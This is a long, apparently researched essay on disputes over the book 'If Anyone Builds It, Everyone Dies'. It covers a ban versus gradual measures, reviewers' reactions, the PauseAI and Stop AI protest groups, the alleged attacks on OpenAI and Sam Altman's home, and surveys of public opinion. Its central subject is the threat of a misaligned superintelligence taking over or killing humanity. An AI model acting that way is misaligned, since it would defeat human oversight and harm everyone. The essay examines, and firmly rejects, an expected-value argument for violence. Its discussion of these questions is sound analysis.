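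MacAskill thought a ban was extremely unlikely and could do harm if governments designed it badly, for instance by stopping the leading companies while others caught up. He preferred an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI down when it starts to improve itself. Scott Alexander described a similar attitude in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025), writing that most people in AI safety, himself included, see a "5 or 15 or 30 percent" chance of catastrophe and look for the least bad gradual measures. He said MIRI considers such measures as inadequate as a hard hat against an asteroid.

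People's estimates of the extinction risk affect this choice but do not settle it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a ban removes 80% of the risk, but its harms, including delayed medicines and some danger of war, are as bad as an extra 5 percentage points of risk. Suppose also that gradual measures do almost no harm and remove either 40% or 70% of the risk, depending on how well they work. The table shows the risk that remains, with the ban's harms added.

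| Risk if nobody acts | Gradual measures that remove 40% | Gradual measures that remove 70% | Ban, including its costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 27% | 23% |
| 30% | 18% | 9% | 11% |
| 5% | 3% | 1.5% | 6% |

If the risk is 90%, the ban is best in either case, and at 5% it is worst. At 30%, the best choice depends on how well gradual measures work, so two people who agree on that risk can disagree about a ban without either making a logical error.

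The table's figures also depend on governments adopting whichever policy an advocate asks for. Suppose a campaign for a ban has a one in ten chance of succeeding, and a campaign for gradual measures that remove 40% of the risk has a one in two chance. Someone who puts the risk at 90% would expect the campaign for a ban to reduce it by 6.7 percentage points on average and the gradual campaign to reduce it by 18. Even a very worried person should then prefer the gradual campaign. But Yudkowsky and Soares think gradual measures achieve almost nothing. If these measures remove only 5% of the risk, the gradual campaign reduces it by about 2 points on average, and the campaign for a ban is the better choice.

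Bensinger and MacAskill argued over a risk of 10%. Bensinger listed several things that he thought had to go right for MacAskill's optimism to be justified, such as alignment being fairly easy and even the most careless companies behaving competently. He did not see how anyone could be more than 90% sure that all of these would happen, which left at least a 10% chance of ruin. Nobody would let their family board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. Soares made the same point about a 25% risk in a post quoted beneath *The title is reasonable*. He found it weird for someone to say that their technology has that chance of killing everyone without adding that the world would be better off if everybody building it, including them, were stopped.

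MacAskill replied that he had been criticising a book that claims near-certain death, not one that claims a 10% risk. He wrote that someone could believe the risk was 10% and that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but that he knew nobody who did. In the example, gradual measures that remove 40% of a 10% risk lower it to 6%, while a ban lowers it to 7%. Either policy is better than doing nothing, so Bensinger is right that a 10% risk is enough to reject an unrestrained race, but MacAskill is right that it does not show that a ban is better than gradual measures.

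Bensinger and MacAskill also disagreed less than it first seemed. Bensinger had read MacAskill as calling on governments to let the race continue, but later admitted that he had been too confident in that reading. MacAskill accepted that he had worded a sentence about regulation badly and that readers might have missed how worried he was. He said the option to slow AI down in the future would be extremely valuable. But he leaned slightly towards thinking that faster development was good for now, because he expected limits on computing power to slow AI's later self-improvement and society to recognize the danger sooner.

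## Whether to recommend a book one only partly believes

People who shared much of the alarm in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had to decide what to say about the book publicly. Recommending it would send readers to a warning they thought important, but also to a claim of near-certain death that many of them thought unjustified. If they criticised it, they might correct that claim but leave some readers thinking there was nothing to worry about.

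### Three ways to respond

Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended the book to general readers, though neither was as certain as Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, Mowshowitz called their confidence extreme but said their core prediction was not. He thought it far less absurd to put the chance of everyone dying at 98% than at 2%. One endorsement on the book's website came from a sceptic, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI center. He wrote that he doubted AI was on course to cause extinction, but that his doubt might be a failure of imagination.

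A reviewer on the Bayesian Investor blog called the first part of the book essential for general readers who were not at least mildly worried about AI. The reviewer also said that Yudkowsky and Soares were overconfident in dismissing some safety strategies, and promised a more detailed account of this for LessWrong.

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris recommended the book despite rejecting its thesis, because he knew of nothing half as good at explaining the basic danger to a lay reader. He expected some readers to believe the parts he thought wrong, but he thought that was better than never meeting a serious argument about AI risk. Before reading the book, he had also worried that it would take the place of a better one by someone more reasonable. He worried less after reading it, because he found it hard to imagine anyone doing much better. He was unsure how bad it would be if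 the book's success made Yudkowsky and Soares more prominent. He did not want officials taking their advice, but thought the harm depended on whose advice they replaced.

Clara Collier saw the temptation to embrace anything that drew attention to AI risk, but resisted it. "Details matter," she wrote, because slightly different accounts of how AI might take over lead to quite different research and policies. She said she cared more about whether the book's arguments were solid than whether it raised awareness, and told newcomers who wanted the real argument to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead. Kelsey Piper similarly wrote in The Argument that the only question that matters about a book making such a claim is whether the claim is correct.

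Collier and Shlegeris differ mainly over whether a reader can accept the book's warning without its policy proposals. Shlegeris advised people to skip the last part of the book, which contains the proposals. Collier thought they could not be neatly separated from the argument, since a limit of eight chips makes sense only to someone who already accepts a very specific picture of the danger. Shlegeris is a counterexample, because he fears misaligned AI and still prefers incremental measures. But he has spent years on the subject, and a reader new to it will not know which parts of the book to discount. It is therefore reasonable to recommend the book with a caveat if the person recommending it explains what is wrong with it, since a general "I don't agree with everything" is not much help to the reader.

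Shakeel Hashim, reviewing the book for Transformer, wanted it to succeed but thought it was too badly written to do so. He agreed that people must at some point stop building more powerful AI until they know how to make it safe, and he praised the book's attack on developers who treat the risks casually. But he found the prose "unbearably smug and self-satisfied". He thought that five pages on Chernobyl and nuclear reactors were out of place, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had made too little use of recent experiments that supported their argument. He also thought they had described their policies in the most shocking way possible, when they could have pointed out that threats of force back all international agreements instead of just talking about bombing data centers.

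One of Hashim's readers asked which of the arguments he disputed. The question was a little unfair, since he had named some, but complaints about style do have the weakness that a reviewer can make them without revealing whether he believes the book. They also depend heavily on taste, and both Shlegeris and Mowshowitz liked the writing. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares were trying to persuade the general public, and if the prose drives readers away, that is a real failure.

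### The quarrel over the title

Some of the harshest complaints were about the book's title alone. Raemon, a LessWrong user, replied to them in *The title is reasonable*. He had heard people say that Yudkowsky and Soares were exaggerating, that their obvious overconfidence would damage the whole field's credibility, and that it was a pity the most visible view was also the most extreme. He rejected the first complaint outright, because their years of consistent writing show that they believe the title. He also did not think they had made any obvious reasoning mistake. He had more sympathy with the third complaint, and suggested that people with a milder view should argue for it publicly.

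Raemon also thought many critics disagreed with the book less than they supposed. The book's claim assumes present methods and knowledge, so critics don't contradict it if they expect researchers to understand AI much better before anyone builds a superintelligence, or expect companies to stop in time. They may still reject the separate demand to shut everything down.

The book's online supplement compares the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend about to swallow poison. Nobody would call the shout dishonest, even though a doctor might save the friend. This is a good defence of the wording, but Yudkowsky and Soares hardly need it because they are nearly certain that the title is true.

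One commenter noticed that "the title is reasonable" can mean either that "everyone dies" is a reasonable belief or that Yudkowsky and Soares acted reasonably in choosing the title. Raemon's case for the second claim is much stronger. Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, accepted the second claim but rejected the first. He thought the book was probably good on balance and that its authors had committed no "great epistemic sin", but he considered them unreasonably overconfident.

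Raemon wondered whether a milder title, like "everyone loses", would have let the whole field support the book. But he recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares had spent about eight years toning themselves down after people told them they were bad at public relations. The two believed that, as a result, OpenAI co-opted effective altruism and started a race.

### Who actually rejects the claim

Raemon, who defends the book, puts the chance that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence at about 60%, and the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe at about 80%. He can honestly say that the book's title is probably true, but 60% is far too low for him to assert it as flatly as the book does, so even he needs Mowshowitz's "probably".

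The gap between Raemon's two figures comes from the possibility that an AI takes over and leaves some people alive. Ryan Greenblatt thought this quite likely, because sparing humanity might take less than a billionth of a powerful AI's resources. He guessed that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about 30% of the time, though he expected it to kill most people on average. Soares answered that an AI would need a reason to give up even that much, and that nobody knows how to give it the right one. He was also willing to count some strange fates as death, such as an AI turning people into something as different from us as dogs are from wolves. Greenblatt did not think the disagreement should affect many decisions, but it made him unwilling to say "everyone dies". He thought the title put off possible allies over a point that hardly mattered.

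Someone whose overall estimate is 25% may or may not reject the book's claim. Suppose they think a superintelligence built with present methods would be 95% likely to kill everyone, and one built after a great advance in understanding only 10% likely to. If they think there is an 18% chance that the first kind gets built, their overall estimate is about 25%. This person agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger of present methods but is more hopeful that people will replace them. Another person at 25% might reject the claim because they think present methods have a good chance of working.

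Nanda is closer to the second person. When Raemon asked which part of the argument he disputed, he said no single part was his real objection. He thought the whole subject was too complicated, and the evidence too thin, for anyone to be 98% sure, and he was not counting on great progress in his own field. A figure above 20%, he thought, was easy to defend and high enough to justify many of the book's conclusions. In a related comment on Raemon's post, someone familiar with Washington wrote that if the American government truly believed AI companies had a 25% chance of killing everyone, "FBI agents would rain out of the sky". The commenter was guessing, and had thought of polling national security officials about it but had not yet done so.

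The hardest case for Raemon is a researcher who thinks their own work would prevent disaster if every company adopted it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt are roughly in this position, though they are less confident. Shlegeris wrote that many of the reasons for hope require every company with a dangerous model to apply safety measures competently, and that it is very unclear whether they will. Greenblatt roughly estimated the risk at the stage when people hand safety research over to AIs, for a company that spends 5% of its resources on preventing a takeover and does not slow down. He put it at about 25% if the company spent that 5% ideally and about 70% if it spent it as he expected. He later thought one of the numbers behind the 70% was too pessimistic.

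Greenblatt therefore agrees that the world is heading for serious danger, but he does not accept the book's claim. Like Shlegeris, he objected to switching between a narrow claim about today's methods and a broader one. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares meant the broader claim to cover the path he expects, in which weaker AIs first do a huge amount of safety research. He asked whether "present understanding" could still describe a world in which a million AIs, all somewhat smarter than a person, had each worked on the problem for a century. Another participant doubted that anyone could get so much work out of AIs without slowing down first. Greenblatt disagreed, but admitted he had not analysed the question properly and might end up more worried.

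Raemon added to his post a concession that people can reasonably disagree about how much methods have to change. He had also defined the book's "it" as an AI capable of defeating humanity. Under that definition, a critic who thinks a superintelligence would lose does not contradict the title, but the title also tells readers much less. A commenter who had reviewed the book favourably had read Yudkowsky and Soares as arguing that the AI would be able to win. Raemon is right that some critics attack a claim the book does not make, but Nanda and Greenblatt understood the book's claim and still rejected it.

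### Signing a statement instead

Liron Shapira tried to show how many LessWrong users agreed with the book. He modeled his post, *We support If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023. He worried that visitors to the site would find mostly criticism and quibbles and conclude that the community Yudkowsky had founded did not back him.

Shapira's first draft described the book's thesis as a "terrifyingly high (15%+)" chance that a superintelligence built in the next decade or two would soon kill everyone. A commenter called this an absurd summary of a much stronger claim. The commenter put the chance of an AI takeover at 45% and the chance of extinction after a takeover at 30%, which multiply to 13.5%, and was unsure whether to sign. Shapira then switched to the book's own wording, but asked people to agree only that it was "likely, or at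 least all-too-plausibly right". Another user did not know what probability that meant.

Some people agreed with the statement without endorsing the book. One put the chance of doom at about 60% and considered the title more true than not, but specified "the statement, not the book", which had seemed underwhelming on a skim. Another had preordered the book and bought two more copies to give away. They wanted a mathematics professor to judge the arguments on their merits, and said the point was the issue, not support for MIRI or any particular book. A third marked agreement with the statement but refused to upvote the post, because votes on LessWrong are supposed to reward interesting arguments, not to display the site's opinions.

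The most persistent critic thought it was meaningless to "support" a book. The critic also feared groupthink, since each signature would encourage the next, and doubted that anyone outside LessWrong cared what its users thought. In the critic's view, the Center for AI Safety's statement had worked because the public listens to famous scientists. Shapira replied that people think better when they know what others believe. The critic did not object to that, and proposed a survey in which readers would rate how probable they found claims quoted from the book. Shapira agreed that this would be a stronger signal.

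The survey would have been better. Shapira told people who were unsure whether his wording fitted them to leave themselves out or flip a coin, so his poll could not show how many were in between. It also grouped someone at 20% who found the thesis "all too plausible" with someone at 99%. But his basic idea was sound, because it let people say publicly that they were frightened without vouching for a whole book.

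### Telling criticism from distancing

Soares found it "surprising and sad" that so many people who worried about AI would not promote the book because it neglected their own theories. He wished they would say that the situation was insane, that they had some ideas that might work, and that they would still prefer everyone to stop. His complaint assumes that they would prefer a stop, which is true of only some critics.

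Greenblatt replied that Soares had misread his motives. His main reason for not promoting the book was that he was unsure whether it would be good or bad for Yudkowsky and Soares to become more prominent representatives of the cause. This is distancing for the sake of reputation, and he said so openly. He added caveats for a separate, intellectual reason. He agreed with large parts of the book but not all of it, so he could not honestly say he agreed with it.

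Other people also had mixed motives. One commenter described arguing to LessWrong users that imperfect safety work might succeed, and to AI enthusiasts that the technology was insanely dangerous. With the enthusiasts, the commenter mentioned the chance of survival mainly to avoid being dismissed as a "99.999% doomer". The remark was meant to protect the commenter's reputation, but it was also sincere. Such distancing becomes misleading when a critic lets listeners believe the disagreement is larger than it is, for example by rejecting the book's title without ever mentioning their own 25% estimate.

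Critics can also be one-sided without meaning to be. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who thought the book had encouraged sensationalism on LessWrong, pointed out that readers look for errors when they dislike a conclusion and overlook them when they like it. Another commenter thought the two sides were judging different things. Some read the book as a contribution to a debate, so they wanted it to answer the best objections and saw its defenders as tribal. Others, who read it as an attempt to alert the world to the danger, thought the objections would make everyone complacent again and saw the critics as careless about the stakes.

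Raemon ended his post by asking readers not to "awkwardly distance" themselves unless it was important. A commenter objected that small disagreements add up and that people have to keep track of them. Raemon admitted that he had written the sentence at five in the morning and did not fully stand by it. He had already suggested a form of distancing he could accept, which was for advocates to say they are not sure about Yudkowsky's total shutdown but do want serious international coordination. An official who hears this learns where the speaker disagrees and what they want done.

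Outsiders do read these exchanges. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by someone who had not thought much about AI risk, picked up the book because of Alexander's review, and then went to LessWrong to see how people there had reacted. Such a reader can check what a critic commits to, though not the critic's motives. For example, the reviewer at Changing Lanes reposted a hostile review with new evidence against that review's main objection. Someone who only wanted to keep clear of the book would have had little reason to do that. A critic who says only "I'm not with them" gives an outsider nothing to check, since that critic could put the risk at 2% or at 60%.

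## Protest groups, lawbreaking and violence

Reviewers could distance themselves from the book by saying they disliked it. Protest groups are harder to disown, because outsiders may blame the whole field for what one member does. Some policy experts therefore avoid protesters altogether. Anton Leicht warned, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that popular campaigning would associate reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Protesters who obey the law keep away from those who break it, and almost everyone in the field condemns violence.

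Advocates can also lose allies over violent language alone. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, who hosts a podcast about extinction risk, as its director of public engagement. Transformer reports that the center parted ways with him a little over two weeks later because clips had surfaced of him saying that people ought to respond to the AI race by going to the labs to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once people understood the danger.

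### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the open letter that inspired its name. Goldman (2026), in the Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI*, describes its first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI has since become a network of national groups that mostly hold small demonstrations outside AI companies. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* quotes its demand for a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems". PauseAI forbids its members from breaking the law for the cause, even peacefully.

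PauseAI US is separate from the international PauseAI and concentrates on American politics. Its leader, Holly Elmore, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare. She has called for an indefinite pause. In April 2026 the group held a demonstration on Capitol Hill and arranged meetings with members of Congress. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, wants support from both parties because he saw climate change become a partisan issue. Elmore told Goldman that her group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid association with extreme views, while the international PauseAI runs a Discord server that anyone can join.

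Both groups also reject the label "anti-AI". PauseAI supporters complained in the comments on Transformer's guide that many of them loved technology and opposed only artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can. Transformer added a clarification.

### Stop AI and the hunger strikes

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in PauseAI until they began pressing for civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. PauseAI also says the split happened because its leaders would not let the two men take illegal direct action. Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024.

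Stop AI took its case for breaking the law from earlier movements. Suffragettes and civil rights campaigners got themselves arrested partly to draw attention, and Stop AI's members liked to cite *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a study of nonviolent campaigns by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. According to the LessWrong post *You can't trust violence*, Stop AI had an explicit policy of nonviolence from the start and counted damage to property as violence. Its members broke the law mainly through obstruction. In February 2025 police arrested three protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Later that year someone from the public defender's office walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena for the protesters' trial. In December officers booked Reichstadter into jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away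 from OpenAI's premises.

Stop AI was as hostile to other safety advocates as to the companies. One of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker a murderer. The speaker chairs the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Another person shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, who had been warning about extinction for two years. The group also criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky. One of its best-known supporters was Émile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism. Torres had warned that people who feared extinction from AI might start talking about targeted killings.

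Reichstadter was also one of three people who went on hunger strike outside AI companies in September 2025. He held his strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, while Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi told Transformer that Gandhi had inspired him and that a short PauseAI protest had left him frustrated. He thought that people put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". A hunger strike suits campaigners who want to do more than march but will not break the law, since it risks only their own health.

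In March 2026 Trazzi organised Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco that drew between a few dozen and about two hundred people. The protesters asked the heads of AI companies to commit to pausing if everyone else did. Elmore and Nate Soares both spoke, and Stop AI took part. Four months earlier, PauseAI US had said that it did not work with Stop AI. Attending the same rally doesn't contradict that, but a passer-by would not have known that some of the protesters had expelled others.

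### The lockdown of OpenAI's offices

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. He had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, during an internal dispute. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) cites a report in The Atlantic that he had said, "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me."

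Stop AI said in a statement the same day that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It denounced him and said it had alerted the authorities and the AI companies. *You can't trust violence* says its writer also phoned the companies' security teams to warn them. Torres condemned Kirchner too. PauseAI US repeated its commitment to nonviolence and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded.

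Stop AI could not plausibly deny its connection to its own co-founder, but there is no sign that the group approved of what he allegedly planned, and its members helped to raise the alarm. Transformer reported that PauseAI had an older connection to him, having organised a protest with him in 2024. This is compatible with PauseAI US's statement if the protest came before the split or involved another branch.

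No attack followed. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in May 2026, so no court had heard the allegations against him. Stop AI said in April that it had removed both of its founders in 2025 and that its current leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

An FBI agent's affidavit in the federal *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. About 80 minutes later he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, kerosene and a three-part document. One part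 listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors, another discussed "our impending extinction", and the last was a letter to Altman.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that the state charges carry 19 years to life. He also faces federal explosives and firearms charges, which carry maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years respectively. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (2026), said in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* that it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Some reports left out this condition and said that prosecutors were already treating it as domestic terrorism.

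His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis would make him eligible for mental health treatment instead of prosecution, but that the defence was not seeking this for now, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Maxwell (2026) reported in June, in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, that police had also been looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout.

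Safety groups reacted quickly. On the day of the attack, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI had condemned it by 12 April, and two days later Stop AI described its contact with the suspect.

Some commentators had called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he held no role, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. None of his 34 messages on its Discord server explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. In December 2025 he had written, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, which is standard after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised investigators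 might need them. Elmore added that the server was separate from the channels her American group uses to organise.

Stop AI said Moreno-Gama joined its public forum months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting. A LessWrong commenter had heard that both groups rejected his open interest in violence. That fits Stop AI's account but goes further than PauseAI's, which includes only the one warning. Most of these details come from the groups, which had an obvious interest in minimising the connection, but their accounts do establish that he spent time in both public forums. No evidence has emerged that either group encouraged him.

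### Whether predictions of extinction justify violence

Critics soon blamed the people who had been predicting extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if someone is "driven to extreme action" after hearing figures like Yudkowsky say that extinction is close. She thought anxious young people looking for a purpose could be radicalised without anyone calling for violence. John Alioto, an AI engineer, argued in his debate with Shapira that Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes on data centers had helped create the situation.

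Some critics argue that violence follows logically from the belief that AI will cause human extinction. If extinction were nearly certain, an act with a one-in-a-million chance of saving all of the world's roughly eight billion people would save about 8,000 lives on average. Someone who cared only about the number of lives might then think that killing one person was justified. At a 10% risk of extinction, the average would still be about 800, so the logic, if sound, would also apply to moderates who give lower odds than Yudkowsky.

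But the calculation leaves out the chance that violence makes extinction more likely. *You can't trust violence* argues that terrorism would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and turn AI into a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international cooperation much harder. If an attack is more likely to do harm than good, having eight billion lives at stake strengthens the case against it. Many people would also reject the calculation because they believe murder is wrong whatever it achieves.

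Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published after the attack, that violence would not stop AI because no individual is essential to it. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it had been using. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, since everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compares violence to killing puppies because your child has cancer, which would not cure the cancer however sure you were of the diagnosis. He points out that people who feared nuclear war after 1945 built an international system to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines, because only rules that applied everywhere could help.

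Some readers thought the comparison missed how an attacker reasons. One wrote beneath *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman does influence the race. Another suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten other executives or to prove that he was serious. Moreno-Gama's document supports the second guess, because he wrote that he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". Yudkowsky's point about replacing people does not fully answer someone who wants to send a message. A full answer depends on how the public responds to violence.

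A commenter who had reviewed the research cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read about protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest had no clear effect, with an estimate slightly below zero. Another commenter objected that such experiments don't measure violent groups' power to intimidate people, and that researchers may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. Chenoweth's research also supports nonviolence, but it covers campaigns for independence or a change of regime, which differ from a campaign for a treaty. The evidence therefore can't prove that violence always fails, but it gives no reason to expect that firebombing a house would win support for a ban on superintelligence. The objection about intimidation is weak here because frightened executives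 could hire more guards.

Some readers were uneasy that advocates spent so much time arguing that terrorism would not work, because it could sound as though they would approve if it did. Yudkowsky denied this and pointed to an older essay of his on why good ends do not justify harmful means among humans. Other safety advocates said plainly that trying to murder Altman was evil, but doubted that saying so would persuade anyone already considering it. It is reasonable to argue both that violence is wrong and that it would not work, since the two arguments are addressed to different people.

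One commenter asked what people should do when the law refuses to act, given how much money AI companies can spend on politics. Another disputed Yudkowsky's view that only the state can use force lawfully, citing the English Parliament's war against Charles I, who had violated norms that Parliament was upholding. These are serious objections to the idea that only governments may use force, but they don't justify an attack by one person. Parliament was an established institution with an army and public rules. One person with a petrol bomb still cannot impose a ban in every country, so Yudkowsky's argument against private violence holds even if governments never pass the law he wants.

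The critics' argument about the message's effects is stronger than their argument about its logic. A message heard by millions will reach some people who are unstable or desperate, and they may act on it even if it comes with a careful explanation of why violence would fail. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, recommends toning the message down for this reason. *You can't trust violence* calls it a double standard to blame advocates, because people rarely hold whole movements responsible for political murders, and environmentalists have issued dire warnings for decades with little violence against people. But it concedes that abortion clinic bombings are a counterexample, because the bombers said they were preventing the murder of unborn children. A sincere belief that others are causing mass death has led some people to kill, even though most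 people who shared the belief obeyed the law.

In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, acknowledges that it will become increasingly difficult to convey how dire the situation is without encouraging threats and attacks. People who expect extinction cannot honestly solve this by claiming to expect something milder. They can avoid phrases that sound like instructions, such as Sherman's remark about burning down laboratories, and always say that the remedy is a law.

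Protest groups say they make violence less likely by giving frightened people something else to do. PauseAI warned that the alternative to organised movements was "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, also advised people to engage with such groups, noting that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns about machines. The two incidents give this idea mixed support. Kirchner had helped to found a nonviolent organisation and Moreno-Gama had had access to one for two years, so a peaceful outlet was not enough for either. But Kirchner's colleagues knew him well enough to notice the change and warn people in time, a chance PauseAI did not have with Moreno-Gama because it barely knew him.

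### Who applauded

People who worked on AI safety quickly condemned the attack, but many people outside the field were pleased by it. Transformer quotes an Instagram user asking where to contribute to the suspect's bail fund, and notes that many people who joked about the firebombing posted under what appeared to be their full names. It compares the reaction to the popularity of Luigi Mangione after he was accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Mowshowitz also thought the public was cheering for reasons unrelated to extinction.

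Transformer concludes that the safety community does not lead popular anger about AI. It argues that the community worked behind closed doors for years and left a vacuum that lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals filled. It also argues that safety advocates should build a broad coalition that could turn this anger into votes. Social media comments show that safety groups' condemnations had little influence on the people who were applauding, though such comments are poor evidence of what most people think.

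Other attacks that spring had even less to do with fears of extinction. Days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people for allegedly shooting at Altman's house. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

Moreno-Gama seems to have drawn on both kinds of anger. His username on PauseAI's server was "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and he wrote about human extinction. But according to The Week's *AI*, he had also posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a phrase from outside the AI safety literature.

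## How the public responds to extinction warnings and calls for a ban

Very few people who hear that AI may kill everyone turn to violence. Advocates disagree more about how such warnings affect everyone else. An extreme message might frighten people into supporting regulation, put them off the subject, or make little difference. To find out, researchers would have to measure how worried listeners become, whether they support regulation, and whether they trust the person warning them.

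People can accept part of an extinction warning without accepting all of it. In 2023, a forum member showed Yudkowsky's TIME article to four friends. Two disliked its tone but still wanted more safeguards. A third found the article hard to argue with and compared disagreeing with Yudkowsky to an anti-vaxxer arguing with a virologist, but concluded only that people should slow down.

### Concern about AI

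In some of the earliest tests, in 2023, a nonprofit called the Existential Risk Observatory showed media items about AI and extinction to American and Dutch adults, in ten surveys of 50 people each. Before and after, participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction. By this measure, 26% to 64% of participants became more aware of AI as a threat, depending on the item, and the average was 40%. With only 50 people per item, each item's figure could easily be off by 14 percentage points. Someone who has just read about AI is also likely to think of it when asked the same question again, and the researchers did not check how long the effect lasted. In a follow-up study, *AI X-risk in the news*, the Observatory also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

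Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran much larger experiments to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, about either catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

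The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

Worry about present harms did not consistently fall. It rose slightly in the first experiment. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which was just short of statistical significance after correction. This result did not recur in the larger third experiment, where people in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

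People can hear about extinction without losing interest in bias or job losses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the warnings might still divert funding or regulators' attention, which an experiment on individuals cannot detect. The experiments also varied the topic of the headlines, not how alarming they were, so the results for sober headlines about catastrophic risk may not apply to claims that "everyone dies".

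The closest thing to a test of the maximalist message is a survey at a talk that Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026, based on his book with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes the survey, in which the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

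Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The average rose from about 51% to 57%. The median moved up a full bracket, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which makes the change look bigger than it was. Newcomers shifted most, with nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject becoming more worried and none becoming less worried. Of the ten self-described experts, two became less worried and none became more worried.

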